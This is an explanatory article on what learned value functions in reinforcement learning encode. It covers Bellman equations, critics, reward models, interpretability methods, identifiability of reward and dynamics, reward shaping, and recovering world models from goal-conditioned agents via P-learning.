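# What learned value functions encode in reinforcement learning agents

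## What is a value function, and what would it mean to separate reward from prediction?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Training aims to maximize this reward over time. Many agents contain a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. This estimate is useful for learning but hard to interpret, because it depends both on what earns reward and on what will happen next. A high value may mean that the agent is already at something rewarding, or that something rewarding is several steps away and the agent usually reaches it.

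If a trained network represented reward and prediction separately, people could read what it had learned to treat as rewarding, and perhaps change it, without disturbing what it had learned about the world. Reading or changing the learned reward is harder if the network mixes the two.

### States, rewards and returns

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, which includes everything about the past that matters for the future. The agent picks an action a according to its policy π(a|s), the probability of each action in each state. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), and these probabilities are the dynamics. The reward function r(s) assigns a number to each state. (It can depend on the action too, but the simpler form is enough here.)

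Here the agent collects the reward r(s) when it leaves state s. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026), the agent collects it on arriving at the next state instead, which shifts every reward by one step and changes the algebra a little.

The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away contributes 0.729 to the return. The state value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a, which may differ from the policy's action, and follows the policy after that.

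Because the return from now equals this step's reward plus the discounted return from the next step, values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

The sum runs over possible next states, and P(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′, averaged over the actions the policy might choose. For action values, the first action is fixed, so Q(s,a) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

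Suppose an agent always walks through three rooms, A, B and C, in that order. Only C gives a reward, which is 1, and the episode ends when the agent leaves it. With γ = 0.9, V(C) is 1, V(B) is 0.9 and V(A) is 0.81. In a different environment, with a single room that gives a reward of 0.81 before the episode ends, the value of that room is also 0.81. We therefore can't tell from the value alone whether a room gives a smaller reward itself or leads to a larger one two rooms away.

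The prediction in a value function also covers the agent's own behaviour as well as the environment's, because P(s′|s) includes the policy. A language model writing a single answer is an extreme case. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the dynamics only append that token to the text, so almost everything left to predict is what the model itself will write.

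### How a critic learns, and what it is for

In a three-room corridor a table can hold the values. In anything larger a neural network, the critic, has to estimate them. A common way to train it uses the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r(s) + γ V(s′) − V(s)

The temporal-difference error, δ, is the reward just received plus the discounted value estimate for the next state, minus V(s), the estimate for the state the agent has left. If δ is positive, things went better than the critic's estimate implied, and training raises V(s) by some fraction of δ.

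Suppose every estimate in the corridor starts at zero and the fraction is one half. On the first walk, no estimate changes until the agent leaves C, where δ is 1 and V(C) rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the step from B to C produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so V(B) rises to 0.225. On the third walk, V(A) rises to about 0.1, so value has spread back from the reward by one room per walk.

The reward and the next state's value enter this update only as a sum. The critic gets the same training signal from a reward of 0.45 with nothing after it as from an unrewarded step into a room worth 0.5. So the training objective does not directly favor representing the two separately. A network might still do so if that is an efficient way to estimate values accurately across many states, but only experiments can show whether it does.

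In actor-critic methods, the critic exists to help train a second component, the actor, which is the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the widely used version known as PPO. It runs in a loop:

1. The current policy acts for a fixed number of steps.
2. The critic's estimates for the visited states yield a TD error at each step, and a weighted sum of these errors from each step onward gives the advantage, a measure of how much better the chosen action turned out than the critic's estimate.
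3. Training makes actions with positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in one round (beyond a ratio of 0.8 to 1.2, in the best-scoring setting that Schulman and colleagues tried).
4. The critic's own training shrinks the squared gap between its estimates and target returns, and the loop starts again with fresh data.

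The actor and critic can share one network with two output layers, where the layer that produces the value estimate is called the value head. They can also be separate networks, as in the simulated-robot experiments that Schulman and colleagues used to compare versions of the method. The choice matters to anyone studying the agent's internal activity, because a shared network uses the same activity to choose actions and to estimate value.

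PPO uses the critic only during training. The actor needs no value estimates to pick actions, so engineers can delete the critic before they deploy the agent. (An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value still needs its value function.) What researchers find in a PPO critic is therefore evidence about what the critic learned, and only indirectly about why the deployed agent behaves as it does.

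### Four objects that are easy to confuse

The environment's reward function is a rule, usually one that a person wrote. Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes each of 22 achievements, adds 0.1 when the agent regains health, and subtracts 0.1 when it loses health. The agent receives 1 for mining its first diamond regardless of what any network computes.

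A critic or value head estimates how much reward is still to come under the current policy. This estimate can change even when the reward rule doesn't. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) altered Crafter states and found that a PPO critic's estimate was nearly always highest when a diamond was in view and the agent held the iron pickaxe needed to mine it.

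A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. In the usual recipe, people or another AI system compare two answers to the same prompt, and training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and σ a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. During later reinforcement learning this score plays the part of the environment's reward, and a separate critic often learns to forecast it. Much of the confusion starts there: both networks take in text and put out a number, frequently through the same kind of linear layer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sorts them by the question that each one answers. For a reward model it is how good the whole answer is, and for a value function it is how much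 reward remains from this point.

The difference shows up when a reward model has to score half an answer. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained a standard reward model on top of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Given two complete answers, it picked the better one 92.6 per cent of the time. Given only the first halves, it was right 51.1 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Its training had used only the score at the final token, so the scores before that were mostly noise. The largest standard models reached roughly 60 per cent on first halves.

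Nikulkov then added two terms to the loss. One pulls each intermediate score towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the score at the next token, which has the same structure as a TD update. Accuracy on half-answers rose to 84.7 per cent, while accuracy on full answers barely changed. The title therefore slightly overstates the result, since an ordinary reward model isn't already a value function, but a modest change in training can turn it into an approximate one. Because the modified model forecasts the final score, its output also depends on who will write the rest of the answer, which doesn't matter when a model scores only finished answers.

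Some models fall between these two. An outcome reward model, like a value function, predicts at every token whether the answer will end up correct. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their training targets come from different sources. An outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled answers, while a value function usually learns from the current policy's outputs, so its targets change as the policy improves. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, and its labels record whether the step is correct, which may differ from whether the answer is on track to be correct.

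The fourth object is a value estimate that researchers extract from a network that doesn't output one. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used TD errors to train a small second network on the internal activations of language models, to estimate the chance that the model would finish with a correct answer. The second network produces this estimate, and how much of it to attribute to the language model is a question about method.

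### Tools for looking inside a network

That second network is a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from another network's activations. If a probe succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about the quantity. But the original network may not use that information or store it separately from other information. A powerful probe may even compute the quantity itself. For example, if the activations contain the positions of the agent and the goal, the probe could calculate the distance between them even if the original network never did. Simple probes, and comparisons with probes on the raw input or on an untrained network, reduce this worry.

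Ablation tests whether a model uses an activation by removing it, often by setting it to zero, and measuring how the output changes. Xu and colleagues zeroed the 1 per cent of neurons in one layer that their probe relied on most, and the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2 to 37.0 per cent. Zeroing a random 1 per cent did not lower accuracy. This shows that the selected neurons matter for mathematics, but it doesn't establish that they represent value. Xu and colleagues warn that their selection may overlap with neurons whose activations are unusually large, and removing those could damage many computations at once. Accuracy on factual recall hardly changed, which is evidence against indiscriminate damage but doesn't rule it out.

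Patching disrupts a network less than deleting an activation does. The researcher replaces the activation with the one that the same network produced on a different input. Suppose we run a critic on a maze with the goal nearby, then on the same maze with the goal far away. If copying one activation from the first run into the second raises the value estimate, the estimate depends on something that activation carries. But the activation may carry several things, and patching moves them all together. Patching can also create a combination of activations that no real input would produce.

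A different difficulty is that single neurons often respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder addresses this with a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often say what a given feature responds to, and the method is good for finding candidates that nobody thought to probe for. But the reconstruction is imperfect, and a different dictionary size may divide the same activations differently. A feature that is active near rewards may represent reward, nearness, or the colour of the goal, so researchers still need ablation or patching to show what it does.

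### Three senses of "separable"

People who ask whether reward and prediction are separable in a value function may have any of three claims in mind.

The weakest is that an ingredient is recoverable, meaning that the values, perhaps with some other known quantity, determine it mathematically. If the dynamics under the policy are known, the Bellman equation rearranges to r(s) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′). For room B in the corridor this gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, which is correct because B gives no reward. Recovering the dynamics from the values is harder, even when the reward is known. Letcher and colleagues describe a maze with one goal, where the best achievable value of a cell d steps from the goal is γ^d. Two cells at the same distance have the same value, so one can tell from the action values that a move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of the two cells it leads to.

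Recoverability depends only on the numbers, so it applies equally to a lookup table, which has no activations. An ingredient is decodable if a probe can read it from a network's activations. For example, a probe on a critic might detect whether the agent's current room pays a reward. An ingredient can be recoverable without being decodable. If we add a room D to the corridor's environment that pays 0.9 and ends the episode, B and D are both worth 0.9, but B's value comes from what follows it, while D's comes from its own reward. A critic could produce identical activations for the two rooms and still get every value right. No probe on those activations could then tell which room pays, although anyone with the full list of values and the dynamics could work it out with one subtraction per room.

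The strongest claim is that reward and prediction are independently editable, meaning that someone can change one inside the network without changing the other. Suppose that in every training maze, a red door marks the room with the reward and is also the only way out. A critic might represent both facts with a single "red door" feature. A probe could read the reward accurately from that feature, but suppressing it to remove the reward would also remove the critic's information about the exit.

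Editing a critic's reward feature might not correct all of its value estimates, even if the feature is clean. If C's reward doubles to 2, the correct values for A, B and C become 1.62, 1.8 and 2. A critic may have a feature that marks C as the rewarded room and separate weights that have settled on 0.81 for A. Editing the feature would correct the estimate for C but leave A's at 0.81. An agent that instead stored how often it expects to visit each room, discounted by delay (the successor representation), could multiply those visits by the new rewards and get all three values right at once, at least while its policy stayed the same. Ordinary critic training doesn't require the critic to store expected visits and rewards separately.

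## Can reward and dynamics be recovered from a value function?

Someone who knows the dynamics can calculate the reward from the values, as with room B in the corridor. But even complete and error-free values do not determine the reward or the dynamics on their own, because many combinations of the two produce the same values.

### Value as visits times rewards

With n states, we can write the values as a column of numbers V, the rewards as a column r, and the probabilities P(s′|s) as an n-by-n matrix P, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. The Bellman equation for all the states at once is

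V = r + γPV

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1, and it equals an infinite sum:

(I − γP)⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

The entry of Pᵗ in row s and column s′ is the probability that an agent starting in s will be in s′ after t steps. The same entry of the inverse, M, adds up these probabilities over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with later steps counting for less. The total is the expected discounted number of visits to s′, so M is the successor representation mentioned earlier. Dayan (1993) introduced it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* to help a learner treat two states alike when they lead to similar future states.

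For the corridor A, B, C with γ = 0.9, the matrix is:

| Starting in | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each row of the table by the rewards (0, 0, 1) and summing gives the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the reward moves from C to B, the same table gives 0.9, 1 and 0. So value is the product of a predictive part, M, and a reward part, r.

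An agent can learn M without knowing P. Each column of M is a value function for a reward of 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else, so the TD update from the previous section works for M too. The only change is that each step produces a list of errors, one for each state the agent might visit (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, *Predictive representations*, 2024).

M depends on the policy as well as the environment. In a small example environment from Carvalho and colleagues, the expected discounted number of visits to one state is 0.16 when the agent moves at random and 0.66 when it follows the best policy. When a new reward changes the agent's behaviour, they expect the old M to give a good first guess at the new values, but not an exact one.

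They also write that the successor representation discards information about individual transitions. That claim is too strong when the table M is exact and complete, since P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ recovers every transition probability under the policy. Multiplying M by r to get the value function loses this information, because it reduces an n-by-n table to n numbers.

### Different worlds with the same values

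In an environment with ten states and no terminal state, the value function is a list of ten numbers, which can't determine the 100 unknowns in the transition matrix P and the rewards. P has 90 free entries, because each of its ten rows must sum to 1, and the rewards add another ten.

In fact, any dynamics at all can be made to fit. Choose an arbitrary matrix P′ and define the reward as

r′ = V − γP′V

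Then r′ + γP′V = V, so V satisfies the Bellman equation for the invented reward and dynamics. That equation has only one solution, so V is their true value function. The same construction works for action values if the reward can depend on the action: r′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P′(s′|s,a) V(s′). *The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses a version of this formula, with V(s′) as the highest action value in s′, to show that any continuous function Q is the optimal Q-function for some reward.

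If the reward depends only on the state, action values carry some information about the dynamics. Two actions in the same state then earn the same immediate reward, so any difference between their Q-values must come from the states they lead to. This rules out some choices of P′ but usually leaves many.

Different rewards and dynamics can produce the same value function, which matters when someone wants to change the reward. For example, with γ = 0.9, state A has a value of 0.9 and state B has a value of 1 in both of the following worlds. In world 1, A gives no reward and leads to B, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In world 2, A gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode, while an agent that starts in B still gets 1.

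| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What follows A | B | The episode ends |
| r(A) | 0 | 0.9 |
| r(B) | 1 | 1 |
| V(A) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| V(B) | 1 | 1 |
| V(A) after setting r(B) to 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The two value functions are identical, but removing the reward from B reduces V(A) to 0 in world 1 and doesn't change it in world 2. In a world between these two, where A leads to B with probability p and otherwise ends the episode, a reward of 0.9(1 − p) in A keeps V(A) at 0.9. Setting r(B) to 0 then leaves V(A) at 0.9(1 − p), which could be anything from 0 to 0.9. So we can't work out from even a perfect value function how the values would change if the reward did. Watching the agent take a few steps out of A would help a great deal, but that information about the dynamics comes from outside the value function.

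### If we know the dynamics

Once we know P, we can compute the reward from the value function as r = (I − γP)V. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Q-functions and reward functions also correspond one-to-one when the policy and dynamics are fixed.

There is a small exception if the reward can also depend on the next state. Suppose pulling a lever leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 1 in either room gives the lever the same Q-value as a reward of 2 in the first room and 0 in the second. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is the only ambiguity when the dynamics are known. The Q-function then fixes the expected reward of every action in every state, but not how that reward is divided among the possible next states.

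Here P includes the policy, so knowing how the environment works may not be enough. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) describes an agent that can take either of two branches, each with a best final reward of 2. The starting state is worth 2 whichever branch the agent will take, so its value doesn't reveal the agent's expected path. Yau and colleagues conclude that the expected path has to be recorded during training, in what they call a belief map. Their proof requires a tie between two best paths, and someone who could inspect the policy could often see which one the agent takes. The A/B example doesn't require a tie, because the environment itself is unknown in that case.

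For a language model, the dynamics are known and deterministic. *From r to Q* (2024) proves a one-to-one match between rewards and optimal Q-functions for such generative models. The match also depends on a reference policy, which must be known.

Real critics are only approximate, though, and the subtraction can make their errors larger. If every value estimate is within 0.1 of the truth and γ is 0.9, the recovered reward can be off by as much as 0.19. In a game where most steps give no reward, errors of that size could be mistaken for small rewards.

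Recorded experience can replace an explicit model of the dynamics. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes a method that infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. The method first estimates Q and V, then computes Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for each recorded step and trains a separate network to predict the result. If the same action sometimes leads to different states, the network learns roughly the average result. The method also clips extreme results before training on them, which reduces the effect of bad value estimates but would also clip any genuine reward that extreme.

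### Reward shaping

Engineers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster, but this practice, known as reward shaping, can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 account by Randløv and Alstrøm of an agent learning to ride a bicycle. The agent received a reward for riding towards its goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles.

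Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that avoids this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, with a potential of zero once the episode has ended. Then add this to the reward for each step from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode, almost everything cancels:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

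The added rewards therefore change the return by −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also show that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, might alter the best policy unless we assume more about the environment.

Under any policy, the value of a state changes from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s). If the potential Φ is the optimal value function, the new optimal values are zero everywhere.

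To see where the information has gone, suppose that room B in the corridor also has a side door that ends the episode without a reward. The optimal values are still 0.81, 0.9 and 1, because the best policy ignores the door. After shaping with Φ = V, the rewards are:

- A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0
- B to C: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0
- leaving C: 1 + 0 − 1 = 0
- B through the side door: 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9

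The best policy still walks to C, but a perfect critic for that policy outputs zero in every room, so its output doesn't show that C matters. The reward now provides the information that the value function provided before, by penalizing the agent immediately for its mistake at the side door.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that adding a potential function Φ to a learner's initial Q-values has the same effect on learning as giving it shaping rewards based on Φ. If one learner receives the shaping rewards, another starts with Q-values higher by Φ(s) instead, and both have the same experiences, then every update changes their tables by the same amount. The tables therefore always differ by exactly Φ, and the two learners choose each action with the same probability under any method that depends only on the differences between Q-values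 within a state, as most do. The proof covers learners that store their Q-values in a table. It doesn't automatically extend to neural networks, where an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

Because of shaping, even a correctly recovered "reward" can contain predictions about the environment. Suppose we save the corridor's shaped rewards as a list of actions: in B, going forward earns 0 and using the side door earns −0.9. Then someone swaps the two doors, so that only the side door leads to C. An agent that follows the saved list will go forward and miss the reward, because the list was correct only for the old layout. The original reward, 1 for C and nothing for the other rooms, would still lead the agent to C. So would the shaped reward if we recalculated it from the room the agent actually reaches. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)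 notes more generally that shaped rewards which average over the old transition probabilities can lead to a different policy when those probabilities change.

Shaping also explains why we can infer less about an agent's reward from its behaviour than from its values. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that makes mistakes, but makes serious ones less often. Even if we knew the dynamics and exactly how likely the agent was to choose each action, we could determine its reward only up to potential-based shaping and the ambiguity about outcomes described above. Knowing the agent's true values would remove the shaping ambiguity, but in practice people often have to estimate those values from behaviour too.

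*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) raises this problem for IQ-Learn, which fits a Q-function to an expert's behaviour and then uses the Bellman equation to obtain a reward. The reward always agrees with the fitted Q-function, but many shaped versions of it explain the behaviour equally well. A penalty term in the training objective determines which version is recovered, and this may not be the expert's actual reward. Extra knowledge can help. The loop-free method above calibrates its estimates using the fact that value is zero after an episode ends. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observing an agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can determine its reward up to a constant.

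### If we know the reward

Knowing the reward helps less, because each state has only one value but may have many possible next states. Suppose room A gives no reward and leads to one of three final rooms, X, Y and Z, which give rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. If V(A) is 0.45 and the discount factor is 0.9, the expected value of the next room must be 0.5. A might always lead to Y, or it might lead to X or Z with equal probability. These two worlds have the same rewards and values, but if Y's reward rises to 1, V(A) becomes 0.9 in the first and stays at 0.45 in the second.

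Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of ambiguity in general. They call a pair of rewards and dynamics a model. Take a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent for those sets if they always give the same result for

r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) v(s′)

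This is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with v in place of V. Adding policies or functions to the sets can only reduce the number of equivalent models. If we know the reward, we can determine the dynamics with enough policies to cover every action and as many linearly independent functions as there are states. A world with 1,000 states requires up to 1,000 functions, and a single policy's value function is only one of them.

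Knowing the value functions of more policies, or even of all of them, doesn't always let us recover the dynamics. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) consider models that give every policy the correct value function, and several different models can meet this condition. If the background of a video game never affects the score, for example, a model can be completely wrong about how the background changes and still get every value right. Planning with any of these models yields an optimal policy, so an agent doesn't need to tell them apart as long as the reward stays the same. Grimm and colleagues argue that the training of MuZero, a game-playing agent that plans with a learned model, approximately enforces this condition. So even an agent's explicit world model may be accurate only about things that affect value.

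Other assumptions can make up for missing information. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* discusses players choosing where to serve, with a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. Together with assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, this reward helps researchers infer how likely the players think each serve is to win the point. Letcher and colleagues show that values for many different rewards can also determine the dynamics. Knowing only the best actions is weaker evidence. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, proves that the best actions for every possible reward on states and actions still don't uniquely determine the transition probabilities, although the best actions for rewards that also depend on the next state usually do.

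### What the output leaves out

These results concern only a value function's outputs. A neural critic's hidden layers may contain much more information.

Two different critics could compute the values in world 1, where A leads to B. The first has two hidden units, which hold the expected discounted visits to A and to B. Their activations are 1 and 0.9 when the agent is in A, and 0 and 1 when it is in B. The output layer multiplies these activations by the rewards, 0 and 1, and adds the results. The second has a single hidden unit, whose activation is 0.9 in A and 1 in B, and outputs that number unchanged.

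Both critics give the same correct values, so they can't be distinguished by their outputs. But in the first critic, changing the output weight for B from 1 to 0 correctly reduces V(A) to 0. The second has no weight that represents only B's reward. A trained critic could resemble either one, or keep reward and dynamics partly separate.

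## Does training on many goals make values reveal a world model?

Two worlds can have the same value function under one reward but different value functions under another, as in the earlier example with rooms A and B. So the value functions for several rewards should narrow down the dynamics more than the value function for one.

Researchers already train many agents on multiple goals. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the network receives a goal g, such as a target position for a robot arm, as an extra input and estimates a value Q(s,a,g) for each state, action and goal. Each goal has its own reward function, but the dynamics are the same for every goal. Letcher and colleagues prove that with enough suitable goals, only one set of dynamics fits the values. They also give a method for extracting those dynamics from a trained agent, but the method works only if we know the rewards.

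### How P-learning works

Q-learning takes the environment as given and adjusts value estimates until they satisfy the Bellman equation. P-learning takes the value estimates as given and adjusts a model of the environment:

1. Hold the trained agent's action values, its policy and the reward function for each goal fixed.
2. Start with a guess at the dynamics, the candidate model.
3. Pick a state, an action and a goal. Work out what the action value would be if the candidate model were correct, by averaging reward plus discounted value over the next states it predicts.
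4. Compare the result with the agent's own action value, and adjust the candidate model to reduce the squared difference.
5. Repeat for other states, actions and goals until the differences stop shrinking.

The next states in step 3 come from the candidate model, so P-learning never has to observe a real transition.

In a finite world, this amounts to solving linear equations. The agent here collects its reward on arrival, so entering state s′ under goal g is worth r(s′,g) + γV(s′,g). We can put these numbers in a table M with a row for each goal and a column for each state. (In the previous section, M was the table of expected visits. The two tables are the same, with rows and columns swapped, if there is one goal for reaching each state and the agent follows the same policy whatever the goal.) For a given state and action, let P be the column of next-state probabilities and Q the column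 of action values, one for each goal. The Bellman equation is then

MP = Q

Each goal supplies one equation, and each possible next state is one unknown. The simplest version of P-learning repeatedly replaces P with P − αMᵀ(MP − Q), where α is a small step size and Mᵀ is M with rows and columns swapped. From an initial guess P₀, this converges to

M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which equals the ordinary inverse if M has one. Otherwise, M⁺Q is the smallest of the best-fitting solutions. So M⁺Q is the part of the answer that the values determine. The second term keeps whatever part of the initial guess has no effect on the action values. If the columns of M are linearly independent, M⁺M equals I, so the second term disappears and the initial guess doesn't matter.

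For example, suppose a button in room A leads to room X with probability 0.8 and to room Y with probability 0.2, and the episode ends on arrival. Goal 1 gives a reward of 1 for reaching either room. The agent's action value is then 1, which gives only the equation P(X) + P(Y) = 1, and this holds whatever the two probabilities are. M⁺Q is (0.5, 0.5). If the initial guess is (0.9, 0.1), the second term adds (0.4, −0.4), so P-learning returns the guess unchanged.

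Goal 2 gives a reward of 1 for X and 0 for Y, so its action value is 0.8. That adds the equation P(X) = 0.8, so the only solution is now (0.8, 0.2), whatever the initial guess. Goal 2 alone would be enough if the method already required probabilities to sum to 1.

The simple update doesn't require the probabilities to be nonnegative and sum to 1. Starting from (0.5, 0.5) with a step size of 0.5, the first step gives (0.65, 0.5), which sums to 1.15. Later steps correct the error in this case, but with too few goals or inaccurate values, the final answer may include negative probabilities. Letcher and colleagues describe a variant that moves the estimate to the nearest valid probabilities after each step. A neural network can also enforce the rule through its output layer.

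### How many goals are enough?

In a finite deterministic world, a single goal is usually enough to reveal the world model. Each action leads to exactly one state, and its Q-value must equal that state's entry in M, so we can identify the state by finding the matching entry. This works as long as no two states have the same entry, which is true for almost every possible reward function. The one-goal maze from earlier is an exception, because cells equally far from the goal have the same entry. Adding a small random number to each cell's reward breaks these ties.

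The values must also be accurate enough to tell the states apart. With one goal, four actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the proof requires errors below about a tenth of the smallest gap between two entries. If a world has 1,000 states with entries between 0 and 1, that gap is at most about 0.001, so the Q-values must be correct to within about 0.0001.

In a finite stochastic world, the general theorem requires at least as many goals as states. The goals must also span the state space, meaning that no state's rewards, listed across all the goals, are a weighted sum of other states' rewards. Having one goal for reaching each state meets both requirements. Even then, recovery fails in rare cases. Letcher and colleagues construct a three-state world in which it fails when the discount factor γ is exactly 1/√2 but works at every other value.

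Fewer goals are enough if each action can lead to at most N states. For almost all reward functions, N − 1 goals suffice if we know which states those are, and 2N − 1 if we don't. In continuous worlds, most of the guarantees require goals that cover a whole region. In worlds that are both continuous and stochastic, the guarantees apply only to agents that follow the same policy for every goal.

Values for one goal, even under many policies and discount factors, generally can't substitute for values for more goals. Suppose again that room A always leads to Y in one world, and leads to X or Z with equal probability in another. This time the agent stays in the room it reaches and, whatever it does, receives a reward of 0 in X, 0.5 in Y or 1 in Z at every step. X, Y and Z are then worth 0, 0.5/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). The average value of X and Z equals the value of Y under every policy and discount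 factor, so A has the same value in both worlds. A second goal that rewards only Y would distinguish them. Letcher and colleagues prove that for any number of states from four upwards, there are worlds with this problem whatever the single reward function is.

### What P-learning recovered from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues trained agents with a form of deep Q-learning in three environments, repeating each experiment with ten random seeds. They then extracted a model from each agent, planned a policy inside that model for goals the agent had never trained on, and tested the policy in the real environment.

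FourRooms is a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms. The new tasks involved reaching a target cell while avoiding unsafe ones.

| Version | Movement | Training goals | Return on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Always in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | In the chosen direction half the time, otherwise to one side | 4 | Within about 1 per cent of optimal |
| Teleporting | Four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1 per cent of optimal |

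The first two results match the theory, but the researchers made an adjustment in each case that helped. In the deterministic version, they added random noise to the rewards to prevent ties. In the windy version, they restricted the extraction method to moves that end in the current cell or one of its four neighbours. This leaves five possible next cells, for which the theory requires four goals.

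The teleporting result took only 20 goals, while the general theorem requires 68. But a teleporting cell leads to only 16 others, and the theorem for limited movement would require 31 goals even without knowing which 16. Needing 20 is less surprising when compared with 31 than with 68.

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. The agent trained on four goals, each a target position for the fingertip, and was rewarded only when the fingertip got close to the target. Its Q-values had a high normalised squared error of 0.57, yet the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. A likely reason is that the Bellman equation depends on how the values of successive states relate, and training enforces that relation on real transitions. If all the values along an unrewarded path are 30 per cent too low, the true dynamics still satisfy the equation.

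The form of the candidate model also helps keep the error small. It predicts the current state plus a learned correction, so if the arm moves little in one time step, even a correction of zero gives a small error. Planning is a harder test, and policies planned inside the extracted model were close to optimal for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far from the centre as any training goal, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint velocities.

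The velocity result is possible even though no training reward depended on velocity. Velocity affects where the fingertip will be a moment later, so it affects the values for position goals. A candidate model that predicted velocities wrongly would usually get those values wrong too.

Letcher and colleagues call this a hidden ability to generalise. The ability belongs to the agent's values combined with an extraction method and a planner, since the agent takes only positions as goals and couldn't pursue a velocity by itself. The values may also have been trained on more than four goals, because training used hindsight experience replay, which relabels past attempts with different goals. The version listed for Reacher normally takes these goals from positions that the arm reached later in the same attempt.

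In MountainCar, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. One agent trained on four goal positions and another on four goal velocities. The model extracted from the first agent had an error of 0.0067 and again supported planning for new goals, such as climbing the hill without exceeding a low speed. The two agents' models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as evidence that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. However, errors that the two models share probably come from something the agents had in common, such as the extraction procedure.

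Finally, the researchers trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes. Agents with higher returns nearly always yielded more accurate extracted models (the rank correlation between return and model error was −0.98). All the agents trained on the same task, and a network that learns more accurate Q-values would be expected to both act better and yield a better model, so the correlation doesn't mean that the better agents were using a world model.

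### What the extracted model tells us about the agent

P-learning needs the reward as an input. In the button example, the agent's value for goal 2 is 0.8. If X gives a reward of 1, the button leads there with probability 0.8. If the reward is 2, the probability is 0.4, and if the reward is 0.8, the probability is 1. More goals don't remove this ambiguity if their rewards are unknown too. Engineers who wrote the rewards can still use P-learning to find out what dynamics the values imply. But it can't reveal what the agent learned to treat as rewarding, because it assumes that this is already known.

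The extracted model is also the product of a second learner, which for Reacher is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. There is less risk here that a powerful probe will compute the answer itself, because P-learning is never given a real next state and so can't learn the dynamics from examples. But it is given other information, such as the list of neighbouring cells in windy FourRooms, and its assumptions can make a model look better than the Q-values alone would justify.

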